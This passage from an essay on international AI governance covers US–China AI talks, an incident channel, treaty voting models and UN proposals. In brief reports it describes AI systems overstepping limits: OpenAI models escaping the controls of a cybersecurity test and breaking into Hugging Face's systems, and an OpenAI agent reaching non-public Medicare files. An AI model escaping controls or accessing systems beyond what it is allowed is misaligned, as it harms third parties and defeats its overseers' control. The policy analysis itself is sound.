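*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to research and uses the nuclear locks as one of its historical examples. It covers four risks of joint work. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as the defences of a power grid. A hostile partner might also use it to do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

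They then considered four areas in which governments or researchers had already begun to cooperate or had proposed doing so. One column of the table covers both risks that concern AI capabilities.

| Area | Effect on AI capabilities | Secrets at risk | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Usually none | Chip designs and data-centre security | A hidden flaw could make cheating look like compliance |
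| Shared protocols | Very little | Few, unless the protocol is very detailed | A state could promote standards that favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Computers and software can serve other research | Details of existing national systems | Tampering, or misuse of the computers |
| Evaluation methods | Some test techniques also improve models | Knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons | Testers may gain access to a rival's model |

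Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and protocols easier for rivals to agree on than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, and verification usually confirms a claim that a developer has already made. For example, nobody learns how to train a better model from a method for checking how much computing power a training run used. Partners could reduce the danger of hidden flaws by developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

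Evaluation is harder because testers must try to get the best performance out of a model to learn how dangerous it is. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A government that shares such a technique may help its rival build a stronger system. Tests for false or biased content carry less of this risk.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on expert judgement rather than on measured outcomes of past projects. They deliberately left out the benefits, so a topic could be easy to share and still not be worth much effort. Research on verification is also far easier to accept than verification itself, but it can help prepare for verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which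 the two governments had signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

Scientists have also found it easier to work together than governments have. Since 2017 China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no major agreement in either government's account. Foreign Minister Wang Yi met the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing that August, and a Chinese press release afterwards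 mentioned a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round did not take place while President Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a nearly ideal subject for rivals, because an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both and the statement revealed no secrets. The agreement probably changed little, however, since neither government is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles.

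Official AI talks then stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found this remarkable given how fast the technology was advancing. In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described a broader aim, which was for the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not mention non-state actors in the remarks carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

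The subject became more specific in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

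On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. By Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, an exchange on testing would be easy if officials only described how they organise tests, and harder if they shared the test questions.

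Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

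| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI's development and governance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | The same dialogue and channel, but for "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken remarks on "joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | A written account of Xi's call for safety cooperation and human control |

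The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the AI passages of the September texts or in the Chinese wording from Shenzhen. It would have meant more than anything they contain, because a minimum is a standard that neither side may fall below. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published in the week after Bessent's interview, found no written statement from the talks that included the military understanding either. Xi's phrase about human control could include military AI, but Beijing could later say it meant something else. The Shenzhen understanding has therefore not clearly reached even common wording, one of the four levels of evidence for a shared norm.

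### Competition alongside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The rules cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. They took effect on the day the two leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

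*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either government to slowing AI development. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that America was ahead and "must stay ahead", and he described Chinese models as dangerous. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

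Chinese officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models, according to Quartz (2026). A few days before the summit, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the article did not call for slower development and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view. The warning still makes it harder to argue that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI.

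There is also a practical obstacle to the incident channel, which Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, think the two governments should deal with first. AI companies do not currently give their own governments the information such a channel would carry. No American federal law specifically requires a company to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The agreement technology executives signed at the White House in September commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline.

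The Chinese government has more power over its companies. Its internet regulator requires safety tests and precautions against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack technical staff. Lee and Hedlin observe that many of the most experienced people work in research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records or access to its best models.

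Lee and Hedlin's argument is strongest for accidents inside a company. A government that learns of an escaped AI agent only when the developer chooses to report it cannot promise to warn a rival promptly. The argument is weaker for an attack on a bank or a power grid, which national cybersecurity agencies may notice themselves. The channel could begin with such attacks while both countries improve their reporting rules. Lee and Hedlin recommend compulsory testing and independent auditors in the United States, and a clearer division of work in China between agencies with authority and institutes with expertise.

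### What moved the two governments

Incidents in 2026 gave both governments a reason to worry. In the spring the American company Anthropic withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release because hackers might exploit it. In July OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a Chinese commentary, used the July case to argue for incident-reporting arrangements that would apply equally to both countries.

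The dates suggest that these events affected the subject of the talks more than the decision to hold them. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May, so the July break-in cannot have caused that agreement, though Mythos fits Bessent's concern about non-state actors. The proposal for an alert system came two months after the break-in. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing had another reason to favour such a system, since a government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack by its rival.

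If fear of incidents had been the main cause, one might expect Washington to have made its own companies report them. It has not, although a president needs Congress to pass a reporting law and can set up a channel without Congress. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also notes that Trump was still publicly rejecting new guardrails during the September talks.

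Leaders' politics explain the timing better. The nuclear statement, the new dialogue and the incident channel all came from meetings between the two presidents, who needed something to announce. Trade gave them further reasons to stay on good terms. In Shenzhen, China wanted the United States to stop expanding its export controls, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump wanted China to buy more American farm products. A promise to talk about AI suits such a meeting because it requires little of either side and sounds responsible.

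According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. That is possible, but Bessent had already announced the dialogue in May, two months before those partnerships.

Unofficial talks supplied ideas in the meantime. At a meeting in October 2025, American and Chinese participants agreed that AI posed risks no country could handle alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). Western and Chinese scientists had discussed verification at separate meetings. Some of these contacts continued during the two years when officials did not discuss AI, so they were not enough to bring about official talks. They probably made it easier to find a subject once the presidents wanted one. No public document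 links the incident channel to a particular unofficial meeting.

### Talks without a secretariat

Bessent led the American side and dealt directly with Chinese officials, with no international secretariat running the talks. International institutions mainly gave the two governments a place and a date to meet. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen because of the APEC summit. In late summer, Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, in North Carolina during a meeting of the G20, a group of large economies. Both countries also signed principles on emerging technologies there, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

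Two governments that want to talk can evidently begin without an organisation's help, but continuing is harder. After the Geneva talks, a permanent office could have kept records, drafted definitions and proposed a date for the next round while the American administration changed, though it could not have made the new administration attend.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks have no international secretariat, and a fixed timetable may matter more than a secretariat for an arrangement between two countries.

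National agencies also matter more at this stage, because someone in each government has to understand the other side's warning and have the authority to act on it. Otherwise an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process", in the words of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

An international staff would become more useful if the two governments wanted someone neutral to examine a disputed incident, or if other countries joined. At present, an American model could cause damage in Kenya or Brazil, and neither country would receive a warning through the channel. Beijing calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance while still favouring a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Kratsios said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward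 global governance". If his view prevails, the two governments may develop a useful practice that never becomes a norm for other countries.

### How such deals fail

The terms may be too vague to guide anyone. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The military understanding has the same problem. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is still "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits,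 commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Vague terms helped the two governments agree quickly, and officials can add definitions later. They could start with a short list of incidents for the incident channel, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent entering another country's networks without permission, so that duty officers know when to call. The military terms will be harder to define because a precise rule might reveal how each side plans to fight.

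A hotline can also fail because nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Washington and Moscow did use their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when both wanted to avoid being drawn into the fighting. The difference was political, but if American and Chinese technicians exchange test messages and minor reports every month, using the channel in a crisis may look less like a concession.

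Disputes over other subjects can interrupt even a narrow and useful dialogue. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings did not resume until 2024. For this reason, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends discussing export controls separately from AI safety and starting with a few technical risks. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese security scholar at Tsinghua University, has made a similar suggestion about chips.

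Keeping the subjects apart rules out some useful bargains. An American offer on chips might persuade China to accept inspections that it would otherwise refuse, much as budget concessions helped Britain in its dispute with Argentina. But a safety agreement that depends on a trade bargain may end when the bargain does. A warning about an escaped AI agent is too urgent to depend on soybean sales, so the incident channel should be separate even if more demanding agreements need a wider bargain.

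The AI talks survived the chip rules of November, perhaps because both presidents still wanted the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle the truce's future and planned tariff cuts. If the truce collapses and officials keep exchanging warnings, that will be much better evidence of a common interest in AI safety than anything the two presidents said while trade relations were good.

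## Choosing the members and the voting rule

The founders of an AI body must decide whom to admit and how many members must approve a rule, and both choices affect how demanding the rule can be. The United States and China needed only each other's consent to announce their incident channel. A UN body can represent 193 states, but it may need the consent of governments that want only minimal rules.

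### Five states and one testing rule

Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly companies must test frontier models. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is the present level, the states' ideal levels are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9. Each state accepts any rule that is at least as close to its ideal as the present level is. The state that wants 1 will therefore accept anything up to 2, the state that wants 2 will accept anything up to 4, and the other three will accept anything on the scale.

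If all five must agree, the strictest possible rule is 2, because the least willing state can block anything higher. If four votes are enough, the limit rises to 4. If three are enough, the states that want 5, 8 and 9 can pass a rule of 8. The state that wants 5 would prefer a milder rule, but it accepts 8 because 8 is closer to 5 than 0 is.

The result also depends on who controls the proposal. A rule of 8 passes if members can only vote for or against it. If members can amend it, the states that want 1, 2 and 5 have the votes to change it to 5, which they all prefer to 8.

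A majority can bind a minority only if the minority has joined a body with that power and stays in it. The states that want 1 and 2 have good reason to stay out. The other three could then form a club with a rule of 8, but the two outsiders would remain at 0.

Payments can bring reluctant states into an agreement. Suppose each point of distance from its ideal costs a state one unit. A rule of 5 leaves the first state 4 points from its ideal, compared with 1 point if there is no agreement, so it needs a payment of 3. The second state needs a payment of 1. The three keener states can therefore raise the unanimous rule from 2 to 5 by paying 4 units in total. Each keener state gains 3 units from the change, or 9 in total, so the payment is worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the reluctant states could insist on a rule of 2 as the alternative, which would raise the total payment to 6.

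The three states would not pay for a rule of 8, because it would cost another 6 units and their combined gain would be only 3. The states that want 8 and 9 would gain 3 each, and the state that wants 5 would lose 3.

The last column below adds up the strictness of the rules that apply to the five states.

| Arrangement | Rule | States bound | Total strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 2 | 5 | 10 |
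| All five must agree, with payments | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Club of three | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| A rule of 2 for all, and 8 for the club | 2 and 8 | 5 | 28 |
| Three votes bind everyone | 8 | 5 | 40 |

The two-level arrangement does better than the club alone and needs no payments. The political scientist Michael Gilligan similarly argued in a 2004 article that an agreement has to trade depth against breadth when every member must follow the same rule, but not necessarily when members can accept different levels.

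The totals treat all five states as equally important, which is unrealistic for frontier AI. If the two reluctant states host all the frontier developers, a club of the other three could adopt an excellent rule, but it would not cover any of those developers. A rule of 2 that did cover them might reduce the danger more.

### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom model states that want different amounts of cooperation and settle on one common level. In their model, a body that starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others over time can reach deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody. Reluctant states that join later have to accept the existing rule, when as founders they would have weakened it.

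If all five states found a body that decides by simple majority and allows amendments, they will settle on 5. If only the states that want 5, 8 and 9 found it, they will settle on 8. Suppose the state that wants 2 joins later because members have stopped buying untested models. It and the state that wants 5 would like to weaken the rule, but they have only two of the four votes. If the fifth state also joins, three of the five members would vote to lower the rule to 5. The founders can prevent this by requiring four votes to weaken a rule.

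The European Union grew roughly this way. Six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1957, and later applicants had to accept its existing laws. Britain stayed out at first, applied in 1961 when exclusion from the common market began to look expensive, and joined in 1973.

The strategy works only if the founders can gain from cooperating with each other, control admission, and offer something that outsiders eventually want. A trade bloc meets these conditions easily. A group of careful countries without frontier developers would struggle to gain much from cooperating, because their own tests would do little to protect them from a dangerous model built elsewhere. They might also have to wait years for the countries with frontier developers to join, while those countries' companies established their own practices around the world.

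### A treaty that nobody wants to leave

Scott Barrett was more pessimistic in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He asked how many members a treaty can keep when nobody can force a state to join or stay. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version has ten identical countries. Each unit of safety effort by any country gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. A country that makes an effort of q loses q²/2, so each further unit adds a larger loss than the last. A country acting alone stops at an effort of 1, because any further effort would lose it more than it gains. Members of a treaty also count the benefit to one another, so in a treaty with k members each makes an effort of k.

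| Members of the treaty | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit if that member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A country that leaves a treaty of four cuts its own effort from 4 to 1 and saves 7.5. The three remaining members then reduce theirs from 4 to 3. Total effort falls by 6, which loses the departing country 6 in benefits, so it is 1.5 better off. In a treaty of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so no member gains by leaving. The treaty can therefore hold only three of the ten countries. Its members get 11.5 each, compared with 9.5 without any treaty and 50 if all ten cooperated.

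Barrett concluded that, in general, a self-enforcing treaty can have many members when it improves little on what countries would do alone, but few countries stay in when cooperation would bring large gains. Downs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later, when they studied how much punishment a demanding treaty needs.

The small number follows from the strict assumptions that all countries are alike, that outsiders benefit from the treaty as much as members do, and that the only penalty for leaving is that the others do a little less. The ozone agreements avoided the problem partly by changing these conditions. They limited trade with outsiders and gave money to poorer members.

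AI also differs from the model. Two countries host nearly all the frontier developers, so even a treaty among three countries could cover most of the danger if it had the right members. Members could also keep some benefits to themselves, such as test results, incident warnings or access to their markets. President Macron's idea of making safety principles a condition of market access would work this way. But members can't keep protection from a global catastrophe to themselves, so a government that mainly wants this protection has a reason to let others provide it.

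The two models give such different advice because outsiders in the 1998 model miss out on benefits and eventually want to join, while outsiders in Barrett's model receive the benefits without joining and prefer to stay out. An AI club would need to offer enough members-only benefits to outweigh the temptation to stay out and still receive the shared ones.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated their AI convention with the European Union and eleven other governments, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China did not take part. The American delegation wanted duties for private companies to be optional, while the European Commission resisted a general exemption for these companies.

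The compromise applies the convention's duties to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from other companies, but it can either apply the same duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it when they use AI to protect national security.

Another exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. This is the stage at which governments would most want to know what a frontier model can do. The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that a test interferes in this way if AI agents break into other people's computers during it, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but the convention was written before anyone had to settle such a case.

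Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed the convention when it opened in September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, it had more than a dozen signatories and no ratifications. The United States signed under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify under an administration that rejects global AI governance.

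The convention also makes later changes difficult. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, so if reluctant parties ratify, each will be able to block a stricter rule. A state that did not help negotiate the text can join only if it is invited with the consent of all existing parties. The founders therefore control admission, as the 1998 model recommends, but they began with a broad group and a shallow rule.

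### Every government in the room

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote and usually decides by simple majority, but it cannot bind states to rules on AI. In February 2026 it appointed the members of the UN Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The majority could go ahead despite American opposition because the decision required nothing from American companies.

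The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia put the figures at 170 countries and over 4,000 people in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

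Attendance on this scale is an achievement, but the participants wanted different things. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The Dialogue is for discussion, so it did not have to resolve this difference by adopting a rule.

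Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She encouraged smaller coalitions to act without waiting for everyone, as some had on climate change and human rights. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the Dialogue and the Panel, told Stokel-Walker that governments could give both more power only when they review them, in 2027 or 2028.

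The Security Council can impose binding measures, but only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. On 23 September 2026 France used its turn as president to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit.

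Both leading AI powers are permanent members, and they took opposite positions. Kratsios said a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted each country's elected representatives to make its rules. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). Fu also wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, and he accused certain major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

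China sounded much keener on common rules, but requiring consensus limits how strict they can be. In the example of the five states, consensus produces a rule of 2. It would also let Beijing block inspections of Chinese laboratories. Fu also objected to countries forming technology cliques, which would count against a small club with stricter rules. The American position rules out a global regulator with any substantial requirements. If both governments keep to these positions, a universal body could discuss AI safety and perhaps agree on modest standards, but it could not impose demanding ones on either country.

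### The proposals of autumn 2026

Finland and Norway tried to assemble a group of willing countries. Two days before the Council meeting, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch. Other leaders can still sign.

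The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain capability levels. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

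The call asks for more than the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations did, but no signatory promised to make testing compulsory at home. A company can adopt a protocol itself, but only a government can make the tests mandatory for the company's competitors. The text also doesn't specify the capability thresholds or the new institution's voting rule.

President Macron brought companies into a smaller group. Leaders from eight countries, among them Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, attended his November meeting on AI security with the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting Paris Call commits developers to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). dpa-AFX reported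 that 11 AI leaders had signed it alongside the heads of state and government. Including companies reaches some of the main developers without waiting for their governments, but companies can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

Singapore suggested a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", in the words quoted by Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A framework convention sets out principles and procedures first and leaves most detailed duties for later. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He proposed starting with comparable test methods and reports of incidents across borders, according to Biometric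 Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

The voting rule would matter more in a framework convention than in any of the declarations, because a convention depends on later decisions. Members of the UN climate convention, adopted in 1992, have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so they work by consensus. At Cancún in 2010, the chair had to declare consensus over Bolivia's objection. The Montreal Protocol is a better model. Two-thirds of its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, provided they include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting, and the decision binds all members. In practice, members have preferred consensus, but a government that knows the others could outvote it has less to gain from holding out.

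A similar clause in an AI convention could let a large majority tighten a testing rule as models improve, without a new treaty each time. The clause might also discourage the United States or China from joining. Requiring a separate majority among the countries that host frontier developers would protect them, but with only two such countries, each would have a veto.

At Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres appealed to all UN members. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework he wants would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to apply these measures. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reported that the organisers did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. At the opening, Guterres said he was not assuming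 a one-size-fits-all model. He spoke of common terms and comparable assessments, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

This makes his proposal easier to accept than the word "framework" may suggest. Getting national systems to produce comparable test results is mostly a coordination problem. Independent oversight of frontier developers is a much larger demand, and the Bridgetown call does not specify who would carry it out or how states would approve it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the one-year deadline.

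| Body or proposal | Who is in | Who is missing | How it decides | How much it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | European and other signatories, including the US | China | Amendments need every party's acceptance | Legal duties with wide exemptions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No state is excluded | Discussion only | No specific conduct |
| Finland–Norway call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China, Britain, France | Leaders choose to sign | Testing, incident reports and study of a new institution |
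| Singapore's convention | Would be open to UN members | No text to join yet | Not settled | Safeguards and shared rules, still to be negotiated |
| Bridgetown call | Addressed to all UN members | No known US or Chinese commitment | Not settled | A common framework within a year, with independent oversight |

Help for poorer countries is the obvious side payment in these talks. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures the UN's technology envoy gave at Bridgetown. The fund Guterres has proposed could therefore buy real improvements as well as support for a common rule. But the US and Chinese governments, whose consent is hardest to get, would gain very little from a fund for training and local testing. Concessions on chips or market access would be more relevant to them.

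### Legitimacy and the missing developers

Supporters of universal membership argue that people should have a say in risks they are made to bear. In 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. In June a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. Customers abroad lost a service because of a decision their governments had no part in.

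Mottley said at Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, makes a similar case for Singapore's convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, which notes that countries without major laboratories are already using AI in public services. Wider participation also has a practical advantage, because a government that helped to write a rule will find it easier to defend at home. Balakrishnan argued that no approach would last unless all states had a meaningful stake in it.

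The opposing argument is that a rule has little effect if the main developers and their governments ignore it. "The brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them, Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker. She thought the UN could still ensure that the rest of the world had some influence over the race. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has this problem. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to start negotiations, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty has not taken any warheads out of service, though it may have strengthened the stigma against nuclear weapons.

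For AI, the comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because countries without frontier developers are also customers. If Germany, Canada, Singapore and the other signatories of the Finland–Norway call refused to buy models that had not passed independent tests, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to comply. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments need not wait for a global agreement. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, whereas a world treaty would take years and let companies continue as before in the meantime.

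Buyers have much less power over what happens inside a laboratory. The Australian and Hugging Face incidents occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers. A buyer can demand a report on a finished product but cannot directly inspect a model that the developer has not offered for sale. Rules for that stage need the cooperation of the developer's government. A universal body cannot replace that government's consent, but it may give the rules wider acceptance and help other countries enforce the part that concerns imports.

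### The General Assembly in December

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support before the May 2027 Dialogue. The agenda includes who should set the rules for identifying AI agents, securing them, and holding someone accountable for what they do.

Informal meetings of the Assembly do not normally adopt resolutions, so this one is unlikely to start treaty negotiations. Parliamentarians for Global Action wants a separate resolution to start them. Supporters could probably find a majority for one, even over American opposition, as they did for the Scientific Panel. They would then have to choose, as the nuclear ban's supporters did, between a strong text that the leading powers reject and a weaker one that those powers might sign. Alternatively, they could propose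 a modest rule for all UN members, with a stricter optional protocol for governments ready to go further.

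## Giving the secretariat powers, money and staff

Whichever rule governments choose, they will need a secretariat to prepare their meetings, collect their reports and remind them of their promises. Most secretariats began with this kind of office work. Their staff can rarely order a government to do anything, but they can influence its decisions if they have enough expertise, money and freedom.

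### Six ways to influence a government

Suppose a small AI secretariat wants its members to report serious incidents in the same way. Its head puts incident reporting on the next meeting's agenda, because busy delegates mostly discuss what is on it. The staff then circulate a two-page draft form. From then on the delegates argue about the draft's wording, and a government that wants something quite different has to write its own draft.

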